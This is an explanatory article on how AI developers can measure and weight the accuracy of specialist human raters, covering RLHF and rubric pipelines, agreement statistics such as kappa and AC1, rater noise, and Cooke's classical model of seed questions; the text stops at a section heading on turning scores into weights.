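# Measuring and weighting rater expertise in human feedback for specialist domains

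## Why it is hard to know which expert rater is right

Developers of AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs, and use these judgments, known as human feedback, to train and test the models. A rater is anyone who gives such a judgment, whatever their credentials. Almost any careful adult can rate a birthday poem, but developers need specialists to rate a cancer treatment plan or a tax opinion, and they now buy specialist judgment on a large scale. The start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

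Specialists often disagree, and the developer who hired them usually cannot tell who is right. One response is to estimate each specialist's accuracy and give the more accurate ones more influence. Whether this can work depends on how the judgments are used to train the model, what makes a judgment correct, and when anyone learns whether it was correct.

### How specialist judgments reach a model

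The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank several outputs of a language model. If several people ranked the same output, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The combined rankings train a second program, the reward model, which learns to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A rater's mistake can therefore spread, because the reward model generalises from it to outputs that no person looked at.

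The simplest judgment to collect is a pairwise preference, which records which of two outputs is better, but even this is slow with specialists. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Developers need some rule for the cases where raters differ. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters judged each pair, and the final preference is the average of the three scores closest to one another. If those three differ by more than two points, the pair is left out of reward-model training. This rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing who is right, but it discards an outlying score whether the specialist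 noticed something the others missed or was not paying attention.

A preference records which output won but not why. Rubrics go some way to fixing this. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, and a rater (or another model) marks each criterion as met or not met. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. To turn the marks into a reward for training, developers commonly add up the points of the criteria that an answer meets, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe:

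reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An expert can thus err in writing a criterion, in weighting it or in marking it. Akyürek and colleagues checked the first and the last. A second expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. When two experts marked the same model answers, however, their agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 93.9% has no correction for chance, so the gap between the two figures is probably smaller than it looks, but professionals who accept a criterion can evidently still differ over whether an answer meets it.

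Language models have since taken over much of the marking. PRBench uses one because its agreement with the experts (0.603) was about as high as the experts' agreement with each other. Experts then contribute mainly by writing the criteria, and their expertise seems to matter there. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised a model judge's accuracy by approximately 27%. But expert criteria are scarce. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, which language models had written from reference answers, for its training runs in medicine and science.

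Specialists also give feedback by correcting drafts. A doctor edits a clinical note that a model wrote, and the developer trains the model on the edited version. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) show why these edits are often not ideal training data. They studied 30,000 patient encounters from a commercial note-writing product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's inputs supported. The doctor may have seen a new lab result or spoken to the patient in the corridor. Such an edit can be correct, but a model trained to reproduce it still learns to make up lab results. In their experiments on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, training on the unfiltered edits increased unsupported content.

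Editing an answer may also bias a rater's judgment of it. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), one group of raters wrote criticisms of model answers and another group edited the answers. When the two groups disagreed, the research team found that the critics were right much more often. The team suspected that the editors were reluctant to admit flaws that would take a long time to fix.

### What it means for a rater to be right

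Ground truth is the fact that makes a judgment right or wrong, whether or not anyone can observe it. People often use the same name for a reference standard, which is the label a project treats as correct, such as a biopsy result or a panel's decision, and which may itself be wrong. A rater's accuracy is how often their judgments match ground truth, overall or for one kind of case, but a developer can compute only how often they match the reference standard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow cells, which trained hematologists classify differently. A program that matches 94% of the labels does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time. The paper also treats correctness in this sense as coherence with a professional standard. That is plausible for a borderline cell type but much less so for a drug dose, because whether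 the dose harms the patient does not depend on what the profession thinks.

Agreement is how often raters give the same judgment, with or without a correction for chance. It limits how accurate raters can be on average, but it guarantees very little accuracy. If every GDPval comparison had exactly one right answer and ties were impossible, one rater would be wrong whenever two disagreed. With 29% disagreement, their average accuracy could be at most 85.5%. It could be far lower, since two raters can make the same mistake.

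Nor is accuracy a single number. Take two pharmacists, invented for the purpose, who check whether a model's answers about drug doses are safe. A confusion matrix gives, for each true class, the probability that a rater reports each label:

| The answer is in fact | A reports "unsafe" | A reports "safe" | B reports "unsafe" | B reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
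| Safe | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If a share p of the answers is unsafe, A's overall accuracy is 0.90p + 0.70(1 − p), and B's is 0.60p + 0.95(1 − p). With 20% of answers unsafe, B is more accurate, at 88% to A's 74%. With 60% unsafe, A is more accurate, at 82% to B's 74%. The order flips at about 45%. Which rater is better therefore depends on the mix of cases they will face, though a developer who mainly fears missing a dangerous answer might prefer A for any mix, since B lets 40% of dangerous answers pass. These calculations rely on the rates in the table, which can't be filled in unless someone knows which answers were unsafe.

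### Answers that come now, late or never

Some answers are easy to check. If a model's memo computes the tax due on a sale, anyone competent can redo the sum. Experts hardly differ on such questions. In the benchmark *MKA* (2026), three experts independently marked every criterion pass or fail and reached a kappa of 0.996, which the paper attributes to criteria that specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules. Weighting those three raters by skill would be pointless. But real assignments tend to mix such questions with others. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents on hospital records that *InclusionMed* (2026) describes, has 670 checkpoints in 100 cases. A program verifies some of them by checking the state of the record, while judging the quality of the reasoning and documentation requires a rubric.

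Some answers arrive only after the developer has used the rater's judgment. A radiologist calls a lesion malignant and the biopsy comes back in two weeks; a lawyer predicts that an appeal will fail and the court rules next year. Replicating a doubtful experiment can take even longer. Practical guidance offers little help with these cases. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, divides ground truth into two types. It recommends direct measurement for objective values, with accuracy and confusion matrices, and several human graders with agreement statistics for subjective values such as tone or harmfulness. Whether a lesion is malignant is an objective question, but on the day of labelling the developer has only the methods meant for subjective ones. Once the answer arrives, the developer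 can use it to score the rater in time for the rater's next batch of work.

Sometimes the outcome cannot show which expert was right. Many PRBench prompts pose a real decision, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate. If two lawyers disagree about which strategy is better, the client will take one route, and nobody will observe how the other would have gone. Even a win on the chosen route settles little, because the other might have won sooner or for more money. There may well be a fact about which advice was better, but no one will be able to record it. Some researchers respond by leaving the disagreement in the data. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases from a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, and the study reports where they differed without forcing a consensus.

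Without known correct answers, it is also hard to test the raters. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin flip is sure to match one of them and will look about as good as a doctor. A test made of disputed cases may therefore fail to separate experts from novices, while a test made of undisputed cases can separate them but may only find the people who are good at easy questions.

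### When accuracy is the right thing to ask for

The questions discussed so far all have factual answers, even if some are inaccessible, but many questions that developers ask raters do not. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and each calls for a different way of choosing raters, checking them and combining their answers.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters answer as the developer would. A typical question is whether a model should sound excited or neutral. OpenAI's researchers used raters this way in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, the developer may overrule any rater, since the aim is to copy the developer's view.

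When raters serve as evidence, their judgments give the developer a reason to believe something, including something the developer had doubted. Coyne's example is whether a model is correct about a medication dosage. The judgments can also be evidence of what a community thinks, as when the question is whether certain song lyrics are offensive. Raters with authority give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, typically a representative sample of the public. A jury's verdict similarly binds people who would have decided otherwise. Coyne would ask such a group whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy.

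Weighting raters by accuracy makes sense only when their judgments serve as evidence about a fact. When raters act as an extension of the developer, the developer can measure their fidelity to its own judgment, which settles any disagreement. When raters act as an authority, there is no independent answer for them to match, and giving some members of a representative body more votes for scoring well on a test would defeat the purpose of consulting that body. Evidence about a community's views is a mixed case. If raters report their own reactions, the developer wants the full range, and giving the minority less weight distorts the estimate. (Some raters may have no settled reaction to report.) If raters instead predict how other people would react, they can be right or wrong, and Coyne allows that some may be unusually good at it. For plain facts, Coyne recommends choosing raters for their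 expertise and even excluding those who lack it. Accuracy weights extend this idea by adjusting how much each rater counts.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a rater's test score. Developers often write the "gold" labels they check raters against, a practice Coyne classes as extension. A seed question is one from the rater's field whose answer the organisers know, or soon will, and the rater does not. It measures accuracy only if facts about the world settle the answer, because a question scored against the developer's opinion measures how closely the rater follows that opinion.

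A single judgment can also mix the roles. GDPval's graders considered structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness, so their 71% agreement does not measure how well they knew the facts. Coyne proposes splitting the task into dimensions and running a separate pipeline for each. Rubrics make this split easier, and PRBench already separates criteria for legal accuracy from those for practical utility.

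A developer who has isolated a question of fact, and wants to act on how well each specialist answers it, still has four things to decide. The first is what to measure, which could be overall accuracy, one row of the confusion matrix, the quality of stated probabilities, or an outward sign such as a licence or agreement with colleagues. The second is what to compare it against, which could be answers already known, answers that become known later, or, if neither is available, the reports of other raters. The third is whether the measurement will hold for new cases, since a pharmacist who does well on fifty textbook doses may do badly with a patient whose kidneys are failing. The fourth is what to do with the result. The developer could weight the rater's votes, drop the rater, send the rater only certain kinds of case, or buy a second opinion. An estimate too rough to set a weight may still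 be good enough to show where a second opinion is worth paying for.

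## Credentials, confidence, consistency and agreement as signs of expertise

A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can still check a specialist's licence, ask how sure they are, show them the same case twice and compare their answers with those of colleagues. These signs cost little to collect, but researchers have had to test how closely they track accuracy in settings where somebody knew the correct answers.

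### Credentials and the esteem of colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested reputation directly in *Expert Status and Performance*. They gathered 123 life science specialists in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, ranging from relative novices to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions drawn from unpublished experimental results, regulatory databases and similar sources, and later discussed their answers and answered again.

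The participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated with peer ratings at 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups of near-strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute, and more experienced people tended to get higher peer ratings in every workshop. But peer ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Their correlation with the size of a person's errors, which would be negative if higher-rated people were more accurate, ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant.

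Status and accuracy may still be weakly related. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation of −0.35 would not reach significance, and in nine of the twelve correlations the better-regarded people tended to be more accurate. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 in both rounds, so status would explain roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, far too little to decide which of two specialists to believe. The wording of the questions may also have hidden some expertise. In the workshop on frog biology, the correlation went from 0.19 to −0.47 because several of the most experienced people improved a great deal after the group clarified the questions and compared views.

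Other studies also suggest that status is a weak guide to accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by age, title or employer among 76 participants in an exercise on natural resource management, though the 54 who had published at least one report or paper stated their uncertainty somewhat more realistically than the 22 who had not. In a few studies using the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which scores experts on questions with known answers, the experts also ranked one another, and those rankings correlated negatively with measured performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cited them worked about as well as weighting everyone equally. However, in an early study by Cooke and two colleagues, experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their own field.

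The workshop questions had numerical answers, but the work that AI developers buy often looks more like peer review. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) offer a closer comparison in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They turned 120 published management articles into short pitches that contained only the research question and theoretical framing. They then asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches into four tiers of quality, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the article. The editors were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A group of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers was right 31.7% of the time, but these junior researchers did as well as the editors when the team compared majority votes from panels of equal size. Neither career stage nor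 familiarity with the topic predicted which editors would be accurate.

Two limitations weaken this result somewhat. Each editor rated only eight pitches, so an individual's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which could easily hide a real link with seniority. The journal's tier is also only a proxy for the quality of the idea. An editor who correctly judged an idea weak would be marked wrong if excellent data had helped it get into a top journal. However, a small language model that the team trained on past publication records reached 59.2% accuracy on the same pitches, so the text did contain information about the tier that the editors were not using.

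Credentials are still useful. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own area better than lay people do. But almost everyone in these studies had already passed some selection, and differences in status within a selected group are a poor guide to accuracy. A developer should therefore want a licensed pharmacist to check drug doses, but has little reason to weight a pharmacy professor's ratings twice as heavily as a hospital pharmacist's.

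### Confidence

A developer could use confidence to choose between raters or to identify a single rater's more reliable answers. The workshops give little support for choosing between raters this way, because people's expectations of their own performance closely followed their reputation, which only weakly predicted how well they performed.

The second use works better in some fields than in others. Weather forecasters get clear, personal feedback within days, and Burgman and colleagues cite them as experts whose judgment improves with experience. People who regularly find out whether they were right can learn when to trust their own judgment, but many specialists never find out. The editors Gong and colleagues tested were not significantly more confident in their judgments when they were right than when they were wrong.

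Even where confidence tracks accuracy, it may do so because most people are right about most questions. The psychologist Asher Koriat reported in 2012 that taking the more confident of two people's answers worked well on questions that most people got right and backfired on questions that most people got wrong. People tend to be confident in the popular answer, whether or not it is true. This is a problem for developers, because widespread professional mistakes are among the things they most want specialists to catch.

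### Consistency

A rater who gives the same case different scores on different days must be wrong at least once. Repeating cases is therefore a way to detect error without knowing the answer. Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, though, since a rater who scores everything 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, building on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, proposed an index that also requires the rater to tell cases apart. It is known as the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

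CWS = variance between different cases ÷ variance across repeats of the same case

Suppose that a model recommends a full dose of the same drug to four patients, and that three pharmacists each score the danger from 0 to 10, twice. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so the dose is riskier for patients with worse kidneys. The scores are invented:

| Patient's kidneys | Pharmacist C | Pharmacist D | Pharmacist E |
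|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1, 2 | 9, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Slightly impaired | 3, 4 | 7, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Badly impaired | 6, 7 | 4, 3 | 4, 8 |
| Failing | 8, 9 | 2, 1 | 6, 10 |
| CWS index | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0.83 |

C's average scores for the four patients are 1.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and their variance is 9.67. C's two scores for each patient differ by one point, which gives a variance of 0.5. The index is 9.67 ÷ 0.5, or 19.3. (Some versions multiply the top of the fraction by the number of repeats. This changes the scale but not the order of raters who see each case equally often.)

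D has the same index but ranks the patients in exactly the reverse order, because D consistently treats high blood creatinine as a sign of healthy kidneys, when it is a sign of failing ones. E's ratings of each patient vary by four points, which gives an index of 0.83, but E's average ratings rank the patients correctly. A developer who selected raters on this index would keep D and drop E, although averaging more repeats would reduce E's errors but not D's.

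Any stable habit can produce a high index, even one like giving longer answers higher marks. A low index is more informative, because it means a single score from that rater is worth little. Collecting the data is also difficult with specialists, who may remember an unusual case and repeat their earlier answer. The developer therefore needs to space the repeats well apart or disguise them.

### Level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

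E's wavering is one of several reasons why scores differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguished them in their book *Noise* (2021). Level noise is a difference in general leniency, as when one doctor marks every answer a point lower than another does. Pattern noise comes from raters' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case: a surgeon and an oncologist may be equally strict on average but strict about different treatment plans. Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's judgments of the same case, which may come from fatigue, mood or whatever the rater read just before. (The book counts occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, but the sum below lists it separately.)

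Raters can also share an error, which is bias. For numerical scores, the parts add up:

average squared error = bias² + level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

If the bias is 2 points and the three kinds of noise have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 points, the average squared error is 4 + 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 7.5. Making the raters unanimous without changing their average would reduce this to 4, but no one could detect the remaining error from the scores. Showing raters the same case twice measures only occasion noise. Comparing raters with one another captures all three kinds of noise, but not the bias.

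AI judges have occasion noise too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models score the same news summaries several times. GPT-6 Luna was the least consistent, with scores that differed between two runs 24.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent, at 2.2%. Haiku ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so its consistency is not evidence of good judgment. In a preliminary check, the two models agreed on a wrong verdict, passing a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions under a criterion that forbids them. Haiku's written explanation correctly described the failure, but it still passed the response.

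### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because raters who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different pₑ.

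Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and shuffled. It works for any number of raters, allows for missing labels and can count a one-step difference on an ordered scale as less serious than a three-step one. The choice of statistic can matter a great deal. The journal editors' ratings had a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of kappa to many raters) of 0.047, close to chance, but an alpha of 0.307 when near misses got partial credit. Gong and colleagues conclude that the editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places.

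For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cases. One version counts level noise as disagreement and another ignores it, so projects should state which version they used.

These coefficients can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose that two raters check 100 answers, and "yes" means that the answer is safe:

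| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 90 | 4 |
| First rater: no | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, so pₒ is 0.92. Each says yes to 94 answers, so pₑ for kappa is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Alpha is also 0.29 and the intraclass correlation is about 0.30, but AC1 is 0.91.

The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa puts it at 89% here, so the raters could exceed chance by at most 11 points, and they exceeded it by three. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned instead that raters agree by chance only on items where they are guessing, and he assumed that guessing is rare when nearly all the labels are the same. With two labels, this gives a chance agreement of pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes labels. Here that is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113,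 so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

When one label is much more common than the other, raters can have high raw agreement but low kappa, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox. The low kappa reflects a real problem here, although some treat the paradox as a defect of the statistic. When one rater says yes, the other agrees 96% of the time, but when one says no, the other agrees only a third of the time. That low agreement on "no" should worry a developer who bought these labels to find unsafe answers, and an AC1 of 0.91 would not reveal it.

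Kappa can also change with the proportion of unsafe answers, even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of safe answers and 95% of unsafe answers correctly, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of how many are unsafe. If half the answers are unsafe, their kappa is 0.81. If 2% are unsafe, it falls to 0.25, while AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. A difference in kappa between a cardiology project and a dermatology project may therefore reflect the cases more than the doctors. Reporting the full table of labels with any coefficient would avoid much of this confusion.

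Any agreement coefficient a project chooses would have the same value if both raters had every label backwards, so inferring accuracy from agreement requires further assumptions about how the raters' errors are related.

### When projects aim for agreement

Because agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, one approach is to improve agreement and hope that accuracy follows. Han and Kim tested a version of this with their five AI judges. They split each scoring rubric into small clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. An editor model then rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the editor also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

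On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting other clauses as a control did almost nothing. The method therefore identified which clauses to edit to make the judges agree more with each other. But their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated difference in rank correlation −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), and was, if anything, slightly higher after the control edits. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of ordinary dialogue, the method did not raise the judges' agreement by the amount Han and Kim had set in advance as meaningful.

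The likely explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several readings, and an editor who does not know which one the experts meant may lead all the judges to adopt the wrong one. The evidence is limited, since the judges were AI models and three of the five came from the same family as the editor. But the same thing could plausibly happen when a developer clarifies its guidelines for human specialists. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

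*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows which proposals would have turned out well, so the team had to use agreement among human specialists as the target. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check the result, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. This guards against counting conformity within a pair as agreement.

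Between two proposals for the same question, Baig and colleagues found these rates of agreement, where chance is about 50%:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have raised it only where researchers ended up strongly confident, in 65 of the 353 comparisons. So confidence here predicted agreement, not accuracy, and did so much better after researchers had heard a colleague's objections than before.

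The benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. It also limits each proposal to ten pairs, which leaves 92 pairs in total. The team estimates that other researchers agree with the labels on 77% of these. Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. Much of the rise from 53% came from dropping harder comparisons, so the 77% describes agreement on clear cases, not the researchers' judgment in general.

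The recorded discussions show that the researchers originally disagreed for several different reasons, which a single agreement rate does not distinguish. Some disagreements came from plain errors. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% were about questions that an experiment might one day settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. But 21% arose because the researchers valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in those cases probably neither was wrong.

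The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both as frontier models on general tests of AI agents. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. Removing the question raised the models' scores by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

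A model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgment or may have noticed something they missed, and its score is the same either way. Only a test against results can show that someone who disagrees with the experts is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill this way. A model or human expert repeatedly designs experiments for a fixed research problem, a separate AI agent runs them, and the score depends on how much progress they produce for the computing power they use. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so this result doesn't contradict the one based on agreement with researchers.

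## Scoring experts on questions with known answers: Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to test experts against facts is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Experts answer seed questions, which have known answers, as well as the questions the project needs answered. Their results on the seed questions set their performance weights, which the project uses to combine their answers to the real questions. The model is named after classical hypothesis testing, which supplies its main score. In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, Cooke and Goossens review 45 expert panels that used the model on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear accidents and office rents.

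Those panels estimated numbers, whereas AI developers mostly pay for judgments, such as which of two answers is better. The classical model has a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into probability classes of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. But few projects have used it, and it needs many more seed questions, as Hanea and Nane explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021). A developer could instead test raters on numerical seed questions from their field, but would have to assume that people who estimate numbers well also judge answers well. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another.

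### Choosing the seed questions

Suppose a developer wants pharmacists to judge a model's claims about how well patients tolerate their drugs. A good seed question would be what percentage of patients in a particular trial stopped taking the drug within a year, if the results are due next month. Hanea and Nane prefer questions like this, which ask experts for a prediction in their own subject. Their example is a panel that meets in November to estimate figures on unvaccinated children that the World Health Organization will publish in December. If no such results are due, organisers can ask about past results that are not public, or about future results in a neighbouring subject. Past results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. General knowledge questions are not a good substitute. Cooke and Goossens cite a 1988 study in which performance on almanac questions did not predict performance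 in the experts' own field.

Seed questions should also require the same kind of thinking as the real questions. A pharmacist who remembers or looks up a published figure hasn't demonstrated that thinking. When experts work remotely on questions about past results, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator with them on a video call, but they see no need for one if the answers don't exist yet. If a developer's raters work at home with a search engine, it is therefore much safer to ask them for predictions, because they can't look up the answers.

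Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15, for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions. Even that may be too few to separate similar experts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, used the model to help plan a clinical trial, and they cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. (Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens.)

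Using seed questions takes much less effort when the experts are language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a panel of models weighted by Cooke's method got 85.85% of answers right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with five seed questions per subject. With fifty, it got 87.42%, an increase of about 1.6 percentage points.

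### Statistical accuracy

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If pharmacist F answers 30%, 50% and 70%, F thinks there is a 5% chance that fewer than 30% of patients stopped taking the drug, a 5% chance that more than 70% did, and even odds that the figure is above or below 50%. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, to which F has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

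Once the true values are known, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin. If F's ranges mean what they say, the shares should come out near 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% over many questions. The model measures the mismatch with a statistic:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ 0.05)]

N is the number of seeds, and s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The part in square brackets is the relative entropy between the observed and stated shares, which is zero if they match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to 1). Statistical accuracy is the p-value of this test, the probability that an expert whose ranges are right would show at least this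 much mismatch by chance.

Suppose that F and a colleague, G, each answer ten seed questions. All ten true values fall inside F's ranges, five on each side of F's median, so the bin counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). The calculation is short:

T = 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45)] = 2.1

The p-value is 0.55. G's counts are (3, 2, 2, 3), which means that six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should hold nine in ten. This gives a T of 15.0 and a p-value of 0.002. The table adds two results that lie between theirs:

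| Bin counts | True values outside the range | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 (F) | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (G) | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

F would have scored higher with two misses, because a 90% range that never misses is too wide. The highest possible score on ten seed questions is 0.83, because ten true values cannot split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. An expert needs at least 20 seed questions to score 1.

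Statistical accuracy also differs from accuracy in the everyday sense. A pharmacist who knows nothing about any particular trial, but knows how such percentages usually vary, could give the same wide range every time and score very well. Answers closer to the truth can even lower the score. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts whose answers differ only in four medians, which one expert gets exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the bin below it. The expert with the four exact medians therefore has counts of (1, 6, 2, 1) and scores 0.39, while the other has (1, 4, 4, 1) and scores 0.83.

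Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between scores above about 0.05, especially because the chi-squared distribution fits poorly with only ten seeds. That is sensible advice for reading the scores, but an expert's weight in the model is proportional to the score, so these differences still affect the weights. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) proposes an alternative test that does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

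Real experts often do badly on this measure. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

### Informativeness

The second score rewards experts for committing themselves. Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's stated ranges are compared with a uniform background, which treats every value in the possible range as equally likely. For one question, it is:

I = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

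Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the possible range that the four bins cover. Percentages run from 0 to 100, so F's answer of 30, 50 and 70 gives bins covering 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and I is 0.55. If G answers 40, 50 and 60, the bins cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, and I is 1.15. An expert's informativeness is the average of I over all the seeds.

An expert can get a high score with a wide range. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When a quantity has no natural limits, the score also depends on the other experts' answers. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. One expert's very wide range therefore makes everyone else look more informative.

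### From scores to weights

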